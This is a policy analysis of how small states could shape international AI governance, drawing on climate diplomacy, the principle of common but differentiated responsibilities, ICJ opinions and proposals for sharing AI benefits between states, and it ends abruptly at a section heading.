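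According to the reports, none of these governments demanded a cap on frontier development. The UN secretary-general went further and called for "responsible pacing", according to ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also went further, telling the Security Council that his company would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each release safe, according to The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’*. Small states could at least ask him what evidence would make the company slow down, and who would check it.

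### Whether the islands' methods suit AI

Islanders could point to visible and unequal harm in tide-gauge records, flooded wells and storm costs. Cyclone Pam cost Vanuatu the equivalent of about 64% of its annual economic output in 2015. An AI catastrophe has not happened, so there is no comparable harm to photograph or measure.

Most of the harm that the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) warned about in 1990 was still a forecast, as an AI catastrophe is now. But sea-level rise threatened the existence of the Maldives and Tuvalu in a way that it did not threaten landlocked Switzerland. Human extinction would kill the Swiss and the Tuvaluans alike, so Tuvalu has no special standing to speak for the victims. It can still object that it did nothing to create the danger, but so can most countries, including large ones such as Nigeria, which has more than 200 million people.

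Small states could make a more distinctive claim based on disruption such as the 2022 cyberattack on Vanuatu's government. They could record such incidents and compare the damage per person with that in larger countries. The results could support demands for prompt warnings and technical help, and perhaps for limits on releasing models that are very good at hacking, but would not show that training a more powerful model risks catastrophe.

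The 1.5°C limit gave islanders a simple target against which they could check any proposal. AI has no equivalent. A California law applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but this threshold identifies which developers the law covers. Nobody knows whether it separates safe models from dangerous ones.

The Forum of Small States has the membership for a standing coalition, but its members lack a common interest. The International Science Council (2026) notes that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI run regional hubs in Singapore, a member. AI use among Singapore's small and medium-sized firms rose from 4.2% to 14.5% in a year, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore launches new AI, cybersecurity and quantum-readiness programmes* (2026). Singapore's share of the gains probably puts it closer to State A in the two-state example than to Belize.

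Unequal wealth need not break up a coalition, though. Singapore and gas-exporting Trinidad and Tobago also belong to AOSIS, and they could share a position with much poorer islands because all of them faced rising seas. A rich Forum member may also be more willing to discuss catastrophe, since it has more specialists and fewer urgent problems. Singapore's 2026 speech is an example. There is no evidence that Singapore has kept limits on AI companies off the Forum's agenda, and the other members' answers for the Playbook were mostly about resources.

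Small states can borrow lawyers and policy advisers as easily as AOSIS did, and campaign groups are keen to help. One such group is the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. On its behalf, Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed leaders' calls for pacing and capacity-building but said practical solutions were needed.

Small states can't rely on outside evidence about AI as easily as they can on evidence about climate change. Any competent scientist can check a temperature record, but AI companies hold much of the information about what their newest models can do, and the UN's Scientific Panel on AI can't make them share it.

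The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) had bargaining power in climate talks because the large emitters wanted an agreement that every country would accept. AI companies can train models without any such agreement. Small states have no veto in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and a veto would be of limited use because blocking a bad text would leave the companies as free as before.

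### Leverage that small states still have

Votes are small states' most obvious source of influence. If all 108 members of the Forum voted together, they could carry most General Assembly resolutions without help. They could also offer their support to Washington or Beijing in return for a practical commitment, such as reporting AI incidents to every affected government. This would require them to negotiate as a group, which the Forum was not designed to do.

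States could also seek an opinion from the International Court of Justice, which has considered a catastrophic danger before. In December 1994 the General Assembly asked it whether countries could ever lawfully threaten or use nuclear weapons. The request passed by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions, so near-unanimous support isn't necessary. The Court answered in July 1996 that such threats or use would generally be unlawful, but it could not decide whether this held in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The opinion did not lead the nuclear powers to give up their weapons.

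The UN General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice what a state must do to stop AI companies on its territory from endangering people abroad. The Court would have no treaty on frontier AI to interpret, but it could start from its 1949 ruling that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights. Governments would argue about the word "knowingly", because experts disagree about the danger. However, the Court's climate opinion helps small states by confirming that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies.

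The main problem is how long a court opinion takes. If the Assembly had put its question to the court on the day IMDA published the Playbook, and the court had taken as long as it did with the climate opinion, the answer would have arrived in January 2027, six months after the attack on Hugging Face. An opinion could shape national laws for decades, but small states can't rely on one to stop a company from releasing a model next year.

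Pooling experts would be quicker. The Forum already runs one-week courses for officials, and more than 25 countries have taken part. A permanent team could also test models in members' languages and help governments whose systems had been attacked. If each of the 39 AOSIS members paid $100,000 a year, they could employ about 20 specialists at an average cost of $195,000. Poorer members might need donors to pay their share. The team could help a small ministry judge whether a company's explanation of an incident was plausible, though it could not inspect a secret model.

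Small states could also seek allies among middle powers, which have larger markets and more staff. Several leaders sounded sympathetic at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Brazil's president, Lula da Silva, said that failing to regulate AI and large technology companies would be an "unforgivable historical omission". France's president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted governments to be able to audit models themselves. But he also said France intended to join the race to build frontier AI, so France may be a better ally on testing than on limits.

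Most middle powers have not placed strong duties on developers at home. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examined places that host no frontier developer but have some influence over how others use and regulate AI. Only 22% of the provisions it found were in binding law. Outside the European Union, none of the jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models. Bans were nearly four times as likely to cover uses of an AI system as its capabilities, so authorities would often have to wait for harm before acting.

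The European Union may therefore be the most useful ally, but experts disagree about how far its rules reach. Schwab and colleagues report that some expect companies to sell the same model everywhere and give European customers more paperwork, in which case Belize gains nothing. Others argue that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much. If that is right, a company that makes its model safer to comply with the code also makes it safer for people in Belize, even though Belize had no part in writing the code.

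## Common but differentiated responsibilities applied to AI

The small islands' climate demands drew on common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), a principle that almost every government has accepted. Under this principle, every state must help to solve a shared problem, but some must do more than others. If governments extended CBDR to AI, Belize could ask the United States to accept stricter duties than Belize's without first proving that anyone had broken the law.

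### The wording from Rio to Paris

Governments first agreed on the principle at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Principle 7 of the Rio Declaration bases it on states' "different contributions to global environmental degradation". Developed countries also acknowledged a special responsibility because of the pressure their societies put on the environment and the technology and money they have. The Declaration is not legally binding.

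The climate convention of the same year is binding, and governments chose its words more carefully. Under Article 3(1), they should protect the climate according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and developed countries should therefore take the lead. The article doesn't mention who caused the damage. Rajamani (2026) recounts in *Untangling the Gordian knot* that the United States also proposed amendments to stop the principle from becoming binding or spreading beyond the convention. Rajamani is an Oxford law professor who advised Vanuatu in its climate case, though she writes that the paper is her personal opinion.

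The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied the principle through a fixed list, and only countries on the list had binding emission targets. The list roughly matched OECD membership. Countries had put themselves on it, without any test of income or emissions. South Korea and Singapore grew rich without ever having a Kyoto target.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 has no such list. It repeats the principle, adds the words "in the light of different national circumstances", and lets each government choose its own target. According to Rajamani, China and India could argue that the extra words changed nothing, while the United States could argue that a country's category now changed with its economy.

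### Contribution and capability

Under the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, more can be asked of a state because it contributed more to the problem or because it is more capable of solving it. If a man starts a fire and a passer-by has an extinguisher, both should help put it out, but only the man who started it should pay for the damage.

In climate policy, the countries that contributed most to the problem are mostly also the ones most able to address it. Developed countries produced 57% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, and the least developed countries produced 0.4%. In AI, the two groups overlap less. Switzerland, for example, is rich and has many computer scientists, but it hosts no leading frontier developer.

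Vanuatu's campaign led to the International Court of Justice's July 2025 opinion. In paragraph 148, the court found that states should share the burden equitably, taking account of their historical and current emissions as well as their capabilities and circumstances. Rajamani considers this a significant step because governments had kept historical responsibility out of the treaties. Historical responsibility appears in only one of the decisions governments adopted later, a 2010 text that Mexico drafted and presented to exhausted delegates on a take-it-or-leave-it basis.

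Paragraphs 279–292 cover an older duty, under customary law, to prevent significant harm to the environment. The duty requires due diligence, meaning proper care to prevent harm, but not a guarantee that no harm occurs. The Court held that the care required depends on a state's capabilities, so developed countries must meet a more demanding standard. It did not say whether a history of high emissions also raises the standard. Rajamani calls this omission "telling", and asks whether contribution could count for harms other than climate change, a question the Court left open.

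The Global Observatory's *Whose Responsibility?* argues that the Court gave present capability more practical weight than history. This matters for poor countries because a claim based on history treats help as owed, whereas a rich state can describe help based on capability as generosity. Verfassungsblog's *Cooperation Without Justice?* (2025) points out that the Court also did not specify how much more developed countries must do.

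A government can't rely on this opinion alone to demand AI safety tests. The Court said that CBDR guides the interpretation of treaties and customary rules on the environment but creates no new obligations. The principle covers the emissions from a data centre's electricity, but not the behaviour of the AI models that run there.

Due diligence is easier to apply to AI because it is not limited to environmental law. In a 2007 case between Bosnia and Serbia, the International Court of Justice held that what a state must do to prevent genocide depends partly on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit it. By analogy, the United States would have to do more than Belize to prevent harm by OpenAI, because it can regulate the company. This argument depends only on capability, so it doesn't require calculating each country's contribution to the danger.

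### Who has asked for the principle in AI

The clearest request came in July 2026, just before the Global Dialogue in Geneva, when two civil society groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, called on governments to apply common but differentiated responsibilities in international AI cooperation. According to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026), the Forum describes itself as a coalition of 45 organisations from the Global South, and the Alliance is a network of 26 organisations from Africa, Asia and Latin America.

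CIPESA (2026), a digital-policy organisation for East and Southern Africa, published the full joint statement. The two coalitions argue that a handful of American and Chinese companies dominate AI while communities in the South supply cheap labour, minerals, land, energy and water. They add that trade, tax and intellectual-property rules transfer wealth from South to North. Under the CBDR heading, they call for global commitments to pay for locally led AI infrastructure and models in developing countries.

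This version of the principle is more about money than safety. The coalitions don't say which states should pay or how much, and they don't mention extinction or loss of control. Elsewhere in the statement, they ask for precaution in AI development and a moratorium on selling and using systems that pose a high risk to human rights, such as spyware and autonomous weapons. But they don't propose stricter rules for some states than for others. They also base their case less on who created a danger than on who profited from other people's resources.

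No government is known to have asked for common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) in AI by name. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collected the positions of eleven governments in September, and none of the quoted remarks contains the phrase. The quotations are short, so a government may have used it elsewhere.

Several governments took positions close to this principle. Mia Mottley, prime minister of Barbados, said that every state should have the chance to shape the rules for a technology that affects them all. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Africa linked their claims to the minerals they supply. In Geneva, India's representative said that the world must close "glaring capacity gaps" before the Global South can participate meaningfully, according to Business Standard's *India calls for inclusive, responsible AI governance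 at UN Global Dialogue*. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked for benefit-sharing in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) and objected to a handful of large economies deciding the rules alone.

Governments may have avoided the phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities" because it would bring a thirty-year climate dispute into a new negotiation. A G77 member that used it would also have to say whether the group's frequent partner, China, belongs with the countries that must do more.

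### Guterres on climate and AI

In September 2026, Guterres called the AI and climate crises "chapters of the same story" and wanted developing countries to have an equal voice in both, The Straits Times reported. In the same speech, he named climate change and AI among four "great tests of power", alongside war and the concentration of wealth, according to The Korea Times' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026).

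His comparison is a good argument for giving countries a voice but a weaker one for CBDR, because a country can have too little power over a technology without anyone else having a special duty to pay for it or make it safe.

Guterres asked more of the countries leading the AI revolution than of others. He said they must share information on new safety risks, cooperate on testing and work towards common safeguards (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech*). This is differentiation in substance, but he does not seem to have used the term "common but differentiated responsibilities" (CBDR) for AI. He did use it for climate change at COP31 that November, when he said that CBDR must apply and all countries must do their part (Mail & Guardian, 2026, *Guterres calls for climate justice compact to support developing countries*).

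He also said that voluntary AI pauses limited to a few countries would not work, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). That depends on which countries pause, because a pause by the United States and China alone would cover nearly all current frontier development.

### What the duties could be

In a workable version of this principle, most safety duties could apply to a state once a company on its territory starts training frontier models. How much each state pays could depend more on its wealth. The table shows one possible division.

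| Duty | States that would owe it | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| Make developers spend a minimum share of their research budgets on safety | those hosting a frontier developer | contribution |
| Require independent testing before release, and before risky internal use | those hosting a frontier developer | contribution |
| Ensure that affected governments hear of serious incidents within 48 hours | those hosting a frontier developer | contribution |
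| Pay for testing and emergency response in poorer states | rich states, with more from those hosting developers | both |
| Outlaw AI-assisted attacks, screen orders for dangerous DNA and name a contact for warnings | all | common duty |

Parts of this list already have political support. Jahangir and Hendrix report that Finland and Norway launched an appeal in September for independent evaluation and testing before deployment, and that Norway's government counted 22 leaders as supporters. On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres called for independent evaluation of powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He asked governments to develop a framework within a year. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks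 outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he also wanted comparable risk assessments and better local testing, without a one-size-fits-all model. This approach would allow states to have different duties, but governments would still have to decide which duties each state has.

Even the common duties are harder for some states than for others. High-income countries have about 500 teams that can respond to AI incidents and low-income countries have six, according to figures from the UN's Amandeep Singh Gill in Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. There are roughly 25 low-income countries, so most of them probably have no team. Naming a contact for warnings takes one official, but investigating an attack takes specialists. Article 4(7) of the climate convention addresses a similar problem by making developing countries' efforts depend on rich countries delivering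 the promised money and technology. An AI agreement could require states to name a contact immediately and to investigate attacks once funding arrived.

Enforcement would be difficult if developers' states refused to join. At Bridgetown, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, argued in a video message that market access should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The European Union has a large enough market to try this, but Barbados would need to act with others.

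The choice of measure would greatly affect each country's bill. Suppose governments agreed to spend $1 billion a year on testing frontier models. The next table divides that cost in three ways, using Epoch AI's compute shares, the Scientific Panel's count of notable models, and each economy's approximate share of world output.

| Basis for dividing the bill | United States | China | Everyone else |
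|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute delivered since 2022 | $720m | $100m | $180m |
| Notable models released in 2025 | $550m | $330m | $120m |
| Size of economy | $260m | $170m | $570m |

The first two rows are rough measures of contribution, and the third is a measure of capability. China would pay more than three times as much if the bill were divided by models rather than by compute. Dividing it by the size of the economy would move more than half the bill to countries that host few or no frontier developers. An equal mix of compute and economic size would charge the United States $490 million, China $135 million and everyone else $375 million. The principle does not determine the right mix, and climate negotiators have not agreed on one after more than thirty years.

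### How far AI resembles carbon

A tonne of carbon dioxide from Ohio warms the planet as much as a tonne from Bangladesh, and governments can estimate emissions from fuel use. AI danger has no comparable unit, because two companies could train models with the same amount of compute, one with good isolation and honest testing and the other with neither. Compute therefore measures the scale of AI development better than its danger. It is enough to show that the United States contributes far more to the risk than Belize does, but too crude to settle how responsibility should be divided between the United States and China.

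Much of the carbon dioxide emitted in 1950 is still in the atmosphere, so historical responsibility for climate change has a physical basis. Most AI danger doesn't build up this way. If a company deleted a dangerous model and stopped training new ones, most of its direct contribution to the risk would end. Some would remain, because other companies would still know the methods it had published, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

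An AI agreement could therefore base duties on what companies are doing now, and mostly avoid the argument about history that has troubled climate talks. This would make the agreement easier to negotiate, but would weaken developing countries' claims based on past contributions to the danger. Their claims about past labour, minerals and data would need a separate argument, such as the one in the joint statement.

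AI risk also has far fewer contributors than climate change. Almost every country emits a significant amount of greenhouse gas for its size, but Guterres said at Bridgetown that the capacity to weaponise AI was concentrated in two countries and a limited number of companies. Having fewer contributors should make monitoring easier, but it also makes each one's participation more important. If one medium-sized emitter leaves a climate treaty, the remaining members can still prevent most of the warming that their own emissions would have caused, whereas a single reckless AI developer could cause a catastrophe even if its rivals were careful.

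Poorer states would probably give up less under an AI agreement than under a climate one. India can't meet a strict climate target without changing how millions of people get electricity. Most developing countries host no frontier developer, so they could accept strict rules for frontier training without shutting down any existing work. But they would lose some freedom to build such models later. That matters to India, whose foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, in September defended each nation's right to develop its own models.

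Developing countries would still have to control misuse. People can run open-weight models almost anywhere, and a laboratory that sells dangerous DNA without checks is a threat wherever it is. *Make AI governance a new ‘intersection’ for global cooperation*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, argued that regulatory gaps in any country could become sources of global risk. That is a sound reason to keep the "common" part of CBDR.

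### China as a developing country and a frontier developer

China joined the climate convention as a developing country and had no binding emissions target under the Kyoto Protocol. It produced around a tenth of the world's fossil carbon dioxide in 1990 and produces nearly a third now. If an AI treaty copied the convention's 1992 categories, China would have the same safety duties as Chad, even though it has the second-largest frontier AI industry.

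The joint statement can be read as placing China among the countries owed support. The two coalitions name American and Chinese companies together as the dominant powers. But Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, describes their CBDR proposal as one "between developed and developing countries", which would put China in the developing group.

The International Court of Justice was less rigid about categories, and its opinion places states on a spectrum from developed countries to the least developed. Some states in between have developed considerably since 1992, emit a great deal and have the capacity to do more. Judge Xue Hanqin of China objected that this middle group contained 110 countries and that the Court had given no specific criteria for it. Rajamani agrees that the Court gave no such criteria, but replies that the climate treaties have none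 for their other categories either.

An AI treaty could answer Xue's objection with a threshold based on what a company does. For example, any state, whatever its income, would have to ensure independent testing and prompt incident notices if it hosts a developer that trains a model above an agreed size or one that shows dangerous capabilities in an agreed test. The capability test matters because a Chinese company with fewer chips could still build a model that is very good at hacking.

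In a hypothetical case, five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If safety rules cut each developer's risk to 0.2%, the total falls to about 1%. If one developer is exempt and stays at 2%, the total is about 2.8%. The rules are still well worth having, but the exemption nearly triples the remaining risk.

China has a better case for paying less toward the testing budget, because its income per person is far below America's and it has much less compute. A lower contribution would be reasonable as long as its developers faced the same tests as American ones. Open-weight models may even need stricter testing before release, since nobody can recall them, and that rule would affect China more than most countries.

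Beijing's public statements leave some room for such a bargain. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson said in September that China gives equal weight to development and security in AI, and that no country or company can find effective solutions alone. The day before, the authorities had released a new version of their AI safety framework. China also co-chairs a UN group on AI capacity-building with Zambia, and so already presents itself as helping other countries. These statements and activities do not commit China to letting outsiders test its models.

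### Whether differentiation weakened climate action

Critics can point to the Kyoto Protocol as a warning. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that set limits for rich countries but not for developing ones, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Canada withdrew after giving notice in 2011. Meanwhile, emissions grew quickly in countries without targets. Rajamani writes that this form of differentiation proved unpalatable and led to the protocol's demise.

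The criticism is fair when applied to fixed lists, because a list that cannot easily change will become unfair and gives the countries on it an excuse to leave. An AI agreement that exempted China would probably meet the same opposition in Washington as Kyoto did.

But removing the lists didn't produce enough climate action either. Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, yet Guterres warned at COP31 that national plans would leave the world facing more than 2.5°C of warming even if governments carried them out in full. Under the agreement, each government judges whether its own contribution is fair, and Rajamani finds that states mostly choose indicators that suit them. Voluntary codes for AI companies have the same weakness.

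Equal duties for all states might also have produced no climate treaty. The Global Observatory argues that, in negotiations that depend on consensus, countries will not stick to an arrangement they consider unfair. This argument is weaker for AI, because the United States and China could restrain their companies without the consent of small states such as Belize, but it applies more strongly to duties that every country must carry out, such as controls on misuse. A government that gets no warning of incidents and no help with testing has little reason to spend scarce money policing other countries' models.

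The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best evidence that differentiation can work. Developing countries got about ten extra years to phase out the main ozone-destroying chemicals and a fund to cover their agreed extra costs, but no permanent exemption. Every UN member joined, and the world has since phased out around 99% of those chemicals. When production of one of the banned gases resumed in eastern China after 2010, air-monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan detected the emissions, and production fell sharply by 2019.

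Ozone depletion was an easier problem than AI risk because chemical companies had substitutes to sell. AI developers have no safe substitute for a frontier model, and a monitoring station in Japan cannot detect an untested model in a data centre in Texas or Guizhou. A ten-year delay would be far too long for anyone training such models. Extra time makes sense for a poor state building an incident-response team, because its delay would endanger other countries much less than an untested frontier model would.

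## Proposals for sharing the benefits of AI between states

Benefit-sharing proposals address the concern that a country could get every safety test it asked for under an AI treaty and still earn almost nothing from the technology. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines benefit-sharing as "efforts to support and accelerate international access to AI's economic or broader ...". It divides the options into sharing access to advanced AI systems, sharing the resources to develop them, and sharing the financial proceeds.

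### Access, resources or money

| Form of sharing | Who gives | Who receives | Possible trigger | Cost to the giver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to AI systems | AI companies, or governments that subsidise them | people and firms that use AI | low local income, or a use such as health care | lost sales, and computing power for the extra users |
| Development resources (compute, data, skilled people, training methods) | cloud companies, universities, rich governments | local developers, universities and ministries | a successful application, or joining an agreement | high for chips, much lower for courses |
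| Financial proceeds | AI companies, their shareholders or taxpayers | governments or individuals | profits above a threshold, or an annual budget | the sum transferred |

Access to AI is often the cheapest benefit to share. In January 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. Dennis and colleagues put the yearly cost at 20% or more of average annual income in low-income countries. They suggest charging less in poorer countries, as Netflix does, though some rich customers would falsely claim to live there. OpenAI began selling a cheaper plan in India in August 2025. Some access spreads without any agreement between states because low prices can be profitable.

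Resources are harder to share because each is of little use without the others. A university that receives chips also needs electricity and engineers, who can leave the country. By one count in 2022, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there. Building a frontier model is far beyond most aid budgets, since the compute for a single training run may cost $1 billion by 2027. Sharing resources on a realistic scale would mostly help countries adapt existing models.

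Money is the most flexible of the three, since a government can spend it on AI or on something it needs more. But Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that technology often helps people in need more than money does, because foreign aid tends to come with conditions and distortions. They point to mobile phones, which improved incomes, schooling and public health in poor countries. However, access to AI can also come with conditions, and a recipient with money can buy whatever AI is on sale, so giving technology is clearly better only when the developer won't sell it.

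Dennis and colleagues suggest "sharing governance" as another form of benefit sharing, meaning that developing countries take part in decisions about advanced AI. It is the only form that directly gives these countries a voice.

### The United Nations fund

In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI with a target of $3 billion (United Nations, *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*). His July 2025 report to the General Assembly, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations), had set out how the fund could work. The report sorts countries into five tiers. Tier 0 countries have unreliable internet connections, few experts and usually no AI strategy, while tier 4 countries develop their own large models. An initial $1 billion to $3 billion would help a group of tier 0 countries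 reach tier 1 within two to four years. They would then have basic computing facilities, trial projects in areas such as health or farming, and enough expertise to take part in international talks.

Guterres said $3 billion was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. That is true of Amazon or Alphabet, which each take in more than $300 billion, but $3 billion is almost 5% of Anthropic's annualised revenue. The UN counts 92 members as least developed, landlocked developing or small island developing states. If they shared $3 billion equally, each would get about $33 million, enough to employ 80 specialists for four years at $100,000 a year. That would transform a ministry with two AI specialists. The whole fund would still be smaller than the budget for Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud.

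A global fund would also reach countries that regional funds miss. According to United Nations figures, 48 vulnerable states outside Africa might get nothing from the announcements made by mid-2025, even if the $60 billion African fund announced in Kigali covered the whole continent.

All of Guterres's options for raising the money are voluntary. In one, large technology companies would donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion of transactions, so payment and shopping platforms would probably have to join. He cites the charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year. At that pace, the AI fund would take more than 20 years to fill. The airline charge was also compulsory for passengers in France, whereas technology companies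 could refuse to donate.

Donor governments could instead make binding pledges over 10 to 20 years and sell bonds against them, so that the fund could spend the money immediately. Similar bonds nearly doubled the funding of Gavi, the vaccine alliance, in their first five years. Guterres thinks such bonds would suit data centres, but this seems doubtful. A vaccinated child may stay protected for decades, whereas AI chips could be obsolete long before the donors finish paying for them, so power lines would be a better use of the money.

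His third main option is for creditors to cancel a country's debt if the country invests the same amount in AI. If the country owes $50 million that it could never have repaid, the creditors lose little by cancelling the debt, but the country has to find $50 million for AI that it might have preferred to spend on clinics.

The fund was still a proposal in mid-2026. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, which tracks the request governments made in the Global Digital Compact, marks one milestone, the submission of Guterres's report, as complete. In July 2026 the South Centre was still asking governments to establish the fund.

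Other donors have acted separately. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation promised $1 billion over two years to widen access to AI, according to 24 Chasa's *Бил Гейтс дава 1 млрд. долара*. About $400 million each is for education and health, and $100 million each for farming and for data in neglected languages. WAM's *Global organisations announce five-year goal* (2026) reported that in the same month 60 organisations, including frontier developers, set a five-year goal of making AI work in the languages of 3.4 billion people whom current models serve poorly. Each organisation will contribute its own resources. These efforts could do as much good as a UN fund, but the donors choose the priorities, whereas recipients would have representatives on the steering committee of Guterres's fund.

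### A 1% levy

A compulsory levy would not depend on companies' goodwill. By autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of about $135 billion, according to unaudited and partly unconfirmed figures. A 1% levy on that revenue would raise about $1.35 billion a year, enough to provide the initial sum Guterres wants for the fund in a little over two years.

The same money would do little for household incomes. One in ten people lives on less than $3 a day, and $1.35 billion divided among them is less than $2 each per year. A levy of this size is better suited to paying for shared services such as testing laboratories and language data.

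The levy is also small compared with what State B needs in the two-state example. At a 5% risk of catastrophe, State B needs 0.33 units of the 100 units of winnings to break even. If countries like it had 80% of the world's people, together they would need about 26 units, or a quarter of all the gains. But if users gained as much as sellers, and State B received 0.4 units of the users' gains, it would break even without any transfer. A 1% levy is therefore far too small to make the gamble worthwhile for State B in the first case and unnecessary in the second, though it would still make the division of gains a little fairer.

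The United States would have to agree to tax its own companies and send the money abroad. The record on foreign aid is discouraging. In 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN target of 0.7% of national income, according to Dennis and colleagues.

### The windfall clause

In 2019, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large. The clause could take effect when profits reach a noticeable fraction of the world's economic output. A trust or an international body could distribute the money.

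Suppose the threshold is 1% of world output, or roughly $1.2 trillion of profit a year, and the company promises a tenth of its profit above that. OpenAI and Anthropic are far below this threshold and would owe nothing. A company that made $2 trillion in annual profit would pay $80 billion a year, which is about $10 for every person on Earth and more than 25 times the UN fund.

The promise has a low expected cost while such profits are unlikely, so companies have some reason to sign early. But a company that became that rich could save $80 billion a year by escaping the promise. Such a promise can also change. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. When it restructured in October 2025, it removed the cap and gave the non-profit about a quarter of the shares. The non-profit may still give away a great deal, but foreign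 governments have no right to any of it.

A binding contract would be more reliable if someone outside the company could enforce it. Dennis and colleagues also warn that giving away profits could conflict with directors' duties to shareholders. A public body could avoid both problems by buying shares in AI companies and distributing the dividends, but it would need a lot of money upfront and receive nothing until the companies paid dividends.

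### Token taxes

Governments could tax AI themselves rather than wait for a donor. *Position* proposes a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. At a rate of 10%, a company that billed a customer in Argentina $1 would owe Argentina 10 cents, wherever its computers were. The tax would apply only to final consumers and to AI companies above a certain revenue.

The company could cheat by reporting too few tokens, so the cloud provider running the model would check the count. If that failed, the government would charge a standard rate for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would examine how the company's system generated its answers. *Position* concedes that the first two methods don't work reliably yet. Companies would probably resist the third because it could expose trade secrets. Firms that run open-weight models on their own machines would be even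 harder to tax.

A token tax may also take less from foreign companies than it appears to. Suppose a country's residents spend $50 million a year on foreign AI and a 10% tax raises $5 million. If the companies raise their prices enough to recover $3 million, only $2 million comes from abroad. The government can still spend the full $5 million as it likes, but $3 million of it is a transfer from the country's own residents.

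The revenue would be largest where people use AI most. Brazil or India could raise a useful amount, but a low-income country where fewer than 1% of internet users have adopted ChatGPT would get almost nothing. The tax also has to account for language, because the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than another. *Position* recommends different rates so that this doesn't distort the tax.

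The United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax its digital companies, and a small state could hardly resist alone. *Position* suggests that groups of countries act together. Value-added tax may be an easier place to start, since Kenya and many other countries already charge it on digital services from abroad.

### The South Centre's demands

The South Centre gave the Global Dialogue a list of seven priorities. Governments should:

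1. treat AI training data as a sovereign resource, so that developing countries control its use and benefit from it
2. provide more finance for AI infrastructure, including through the UN fund
3. expand training partnerships, including those between developing countries
4. make knowledge-sharing and technology transfer mandatory
5. promote open-source AI
6. make national rules compatible without making them identical
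7. let developing countries help to set AI standards, safety approaches and evaluation methods

The first five proposals concern gains and the last two concern voice. The South Centre asked for "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes", but its statement doesn't specify who should pay or how much.

The demand about data has a precedent in the Nagoya Protocol, which *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes, crudely, as a deal to pay for genetic resources. Companies usually have to get a rare plant from the country where it grows, but no single government can set the price of Portuguese text, because companies can get it from Portugal, Brazil or Angola. National control of data could also make open-source AI harder to build, because its developers rely on data that anyone can use.

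Technology transfer obligations have a disappointing history. Since 1995, world trade rules have required rich countries to encourage their companies to transfer technology to the least developed countries, but the rules don't require the transfers themselves. To achieve more, an AI agreement would need to specify the technology to be transferred and set a deadline.

### China's organisation

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with its headquarters planned for Shanghai. It reportedly has 29 signatories, about 15% of the UN's membership. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai a year later and urged governments and companies to make AI benefit all countries, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). However, the UN is pursuing its own fund.

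China's earlier Global AI Governance Initiative promised developing countries infrastructure and access to AI products, so the new organisation may also focus on access and resources. Sharing open-weight models would cost China little, because its companies have already paid to train them. Guaranteeing computing power would cost much more, because those companies are short of chips. The type of help provided will therefore be a better measure of the offer than the number of signatories.

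The United States has made similar offers. In 2024 it pledged $100 million to expand AI capacity and access in developing countries. Between 2020 and 2023, its export bank also authorised nearly $8 million in finance to help foreign buyers pay for American AI. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that rivalry between the two powers strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. A developing country can use that rivalry to get better terms, as long as accepting one supplier doesn't mean giving up the other.

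### Gains, risk and voice

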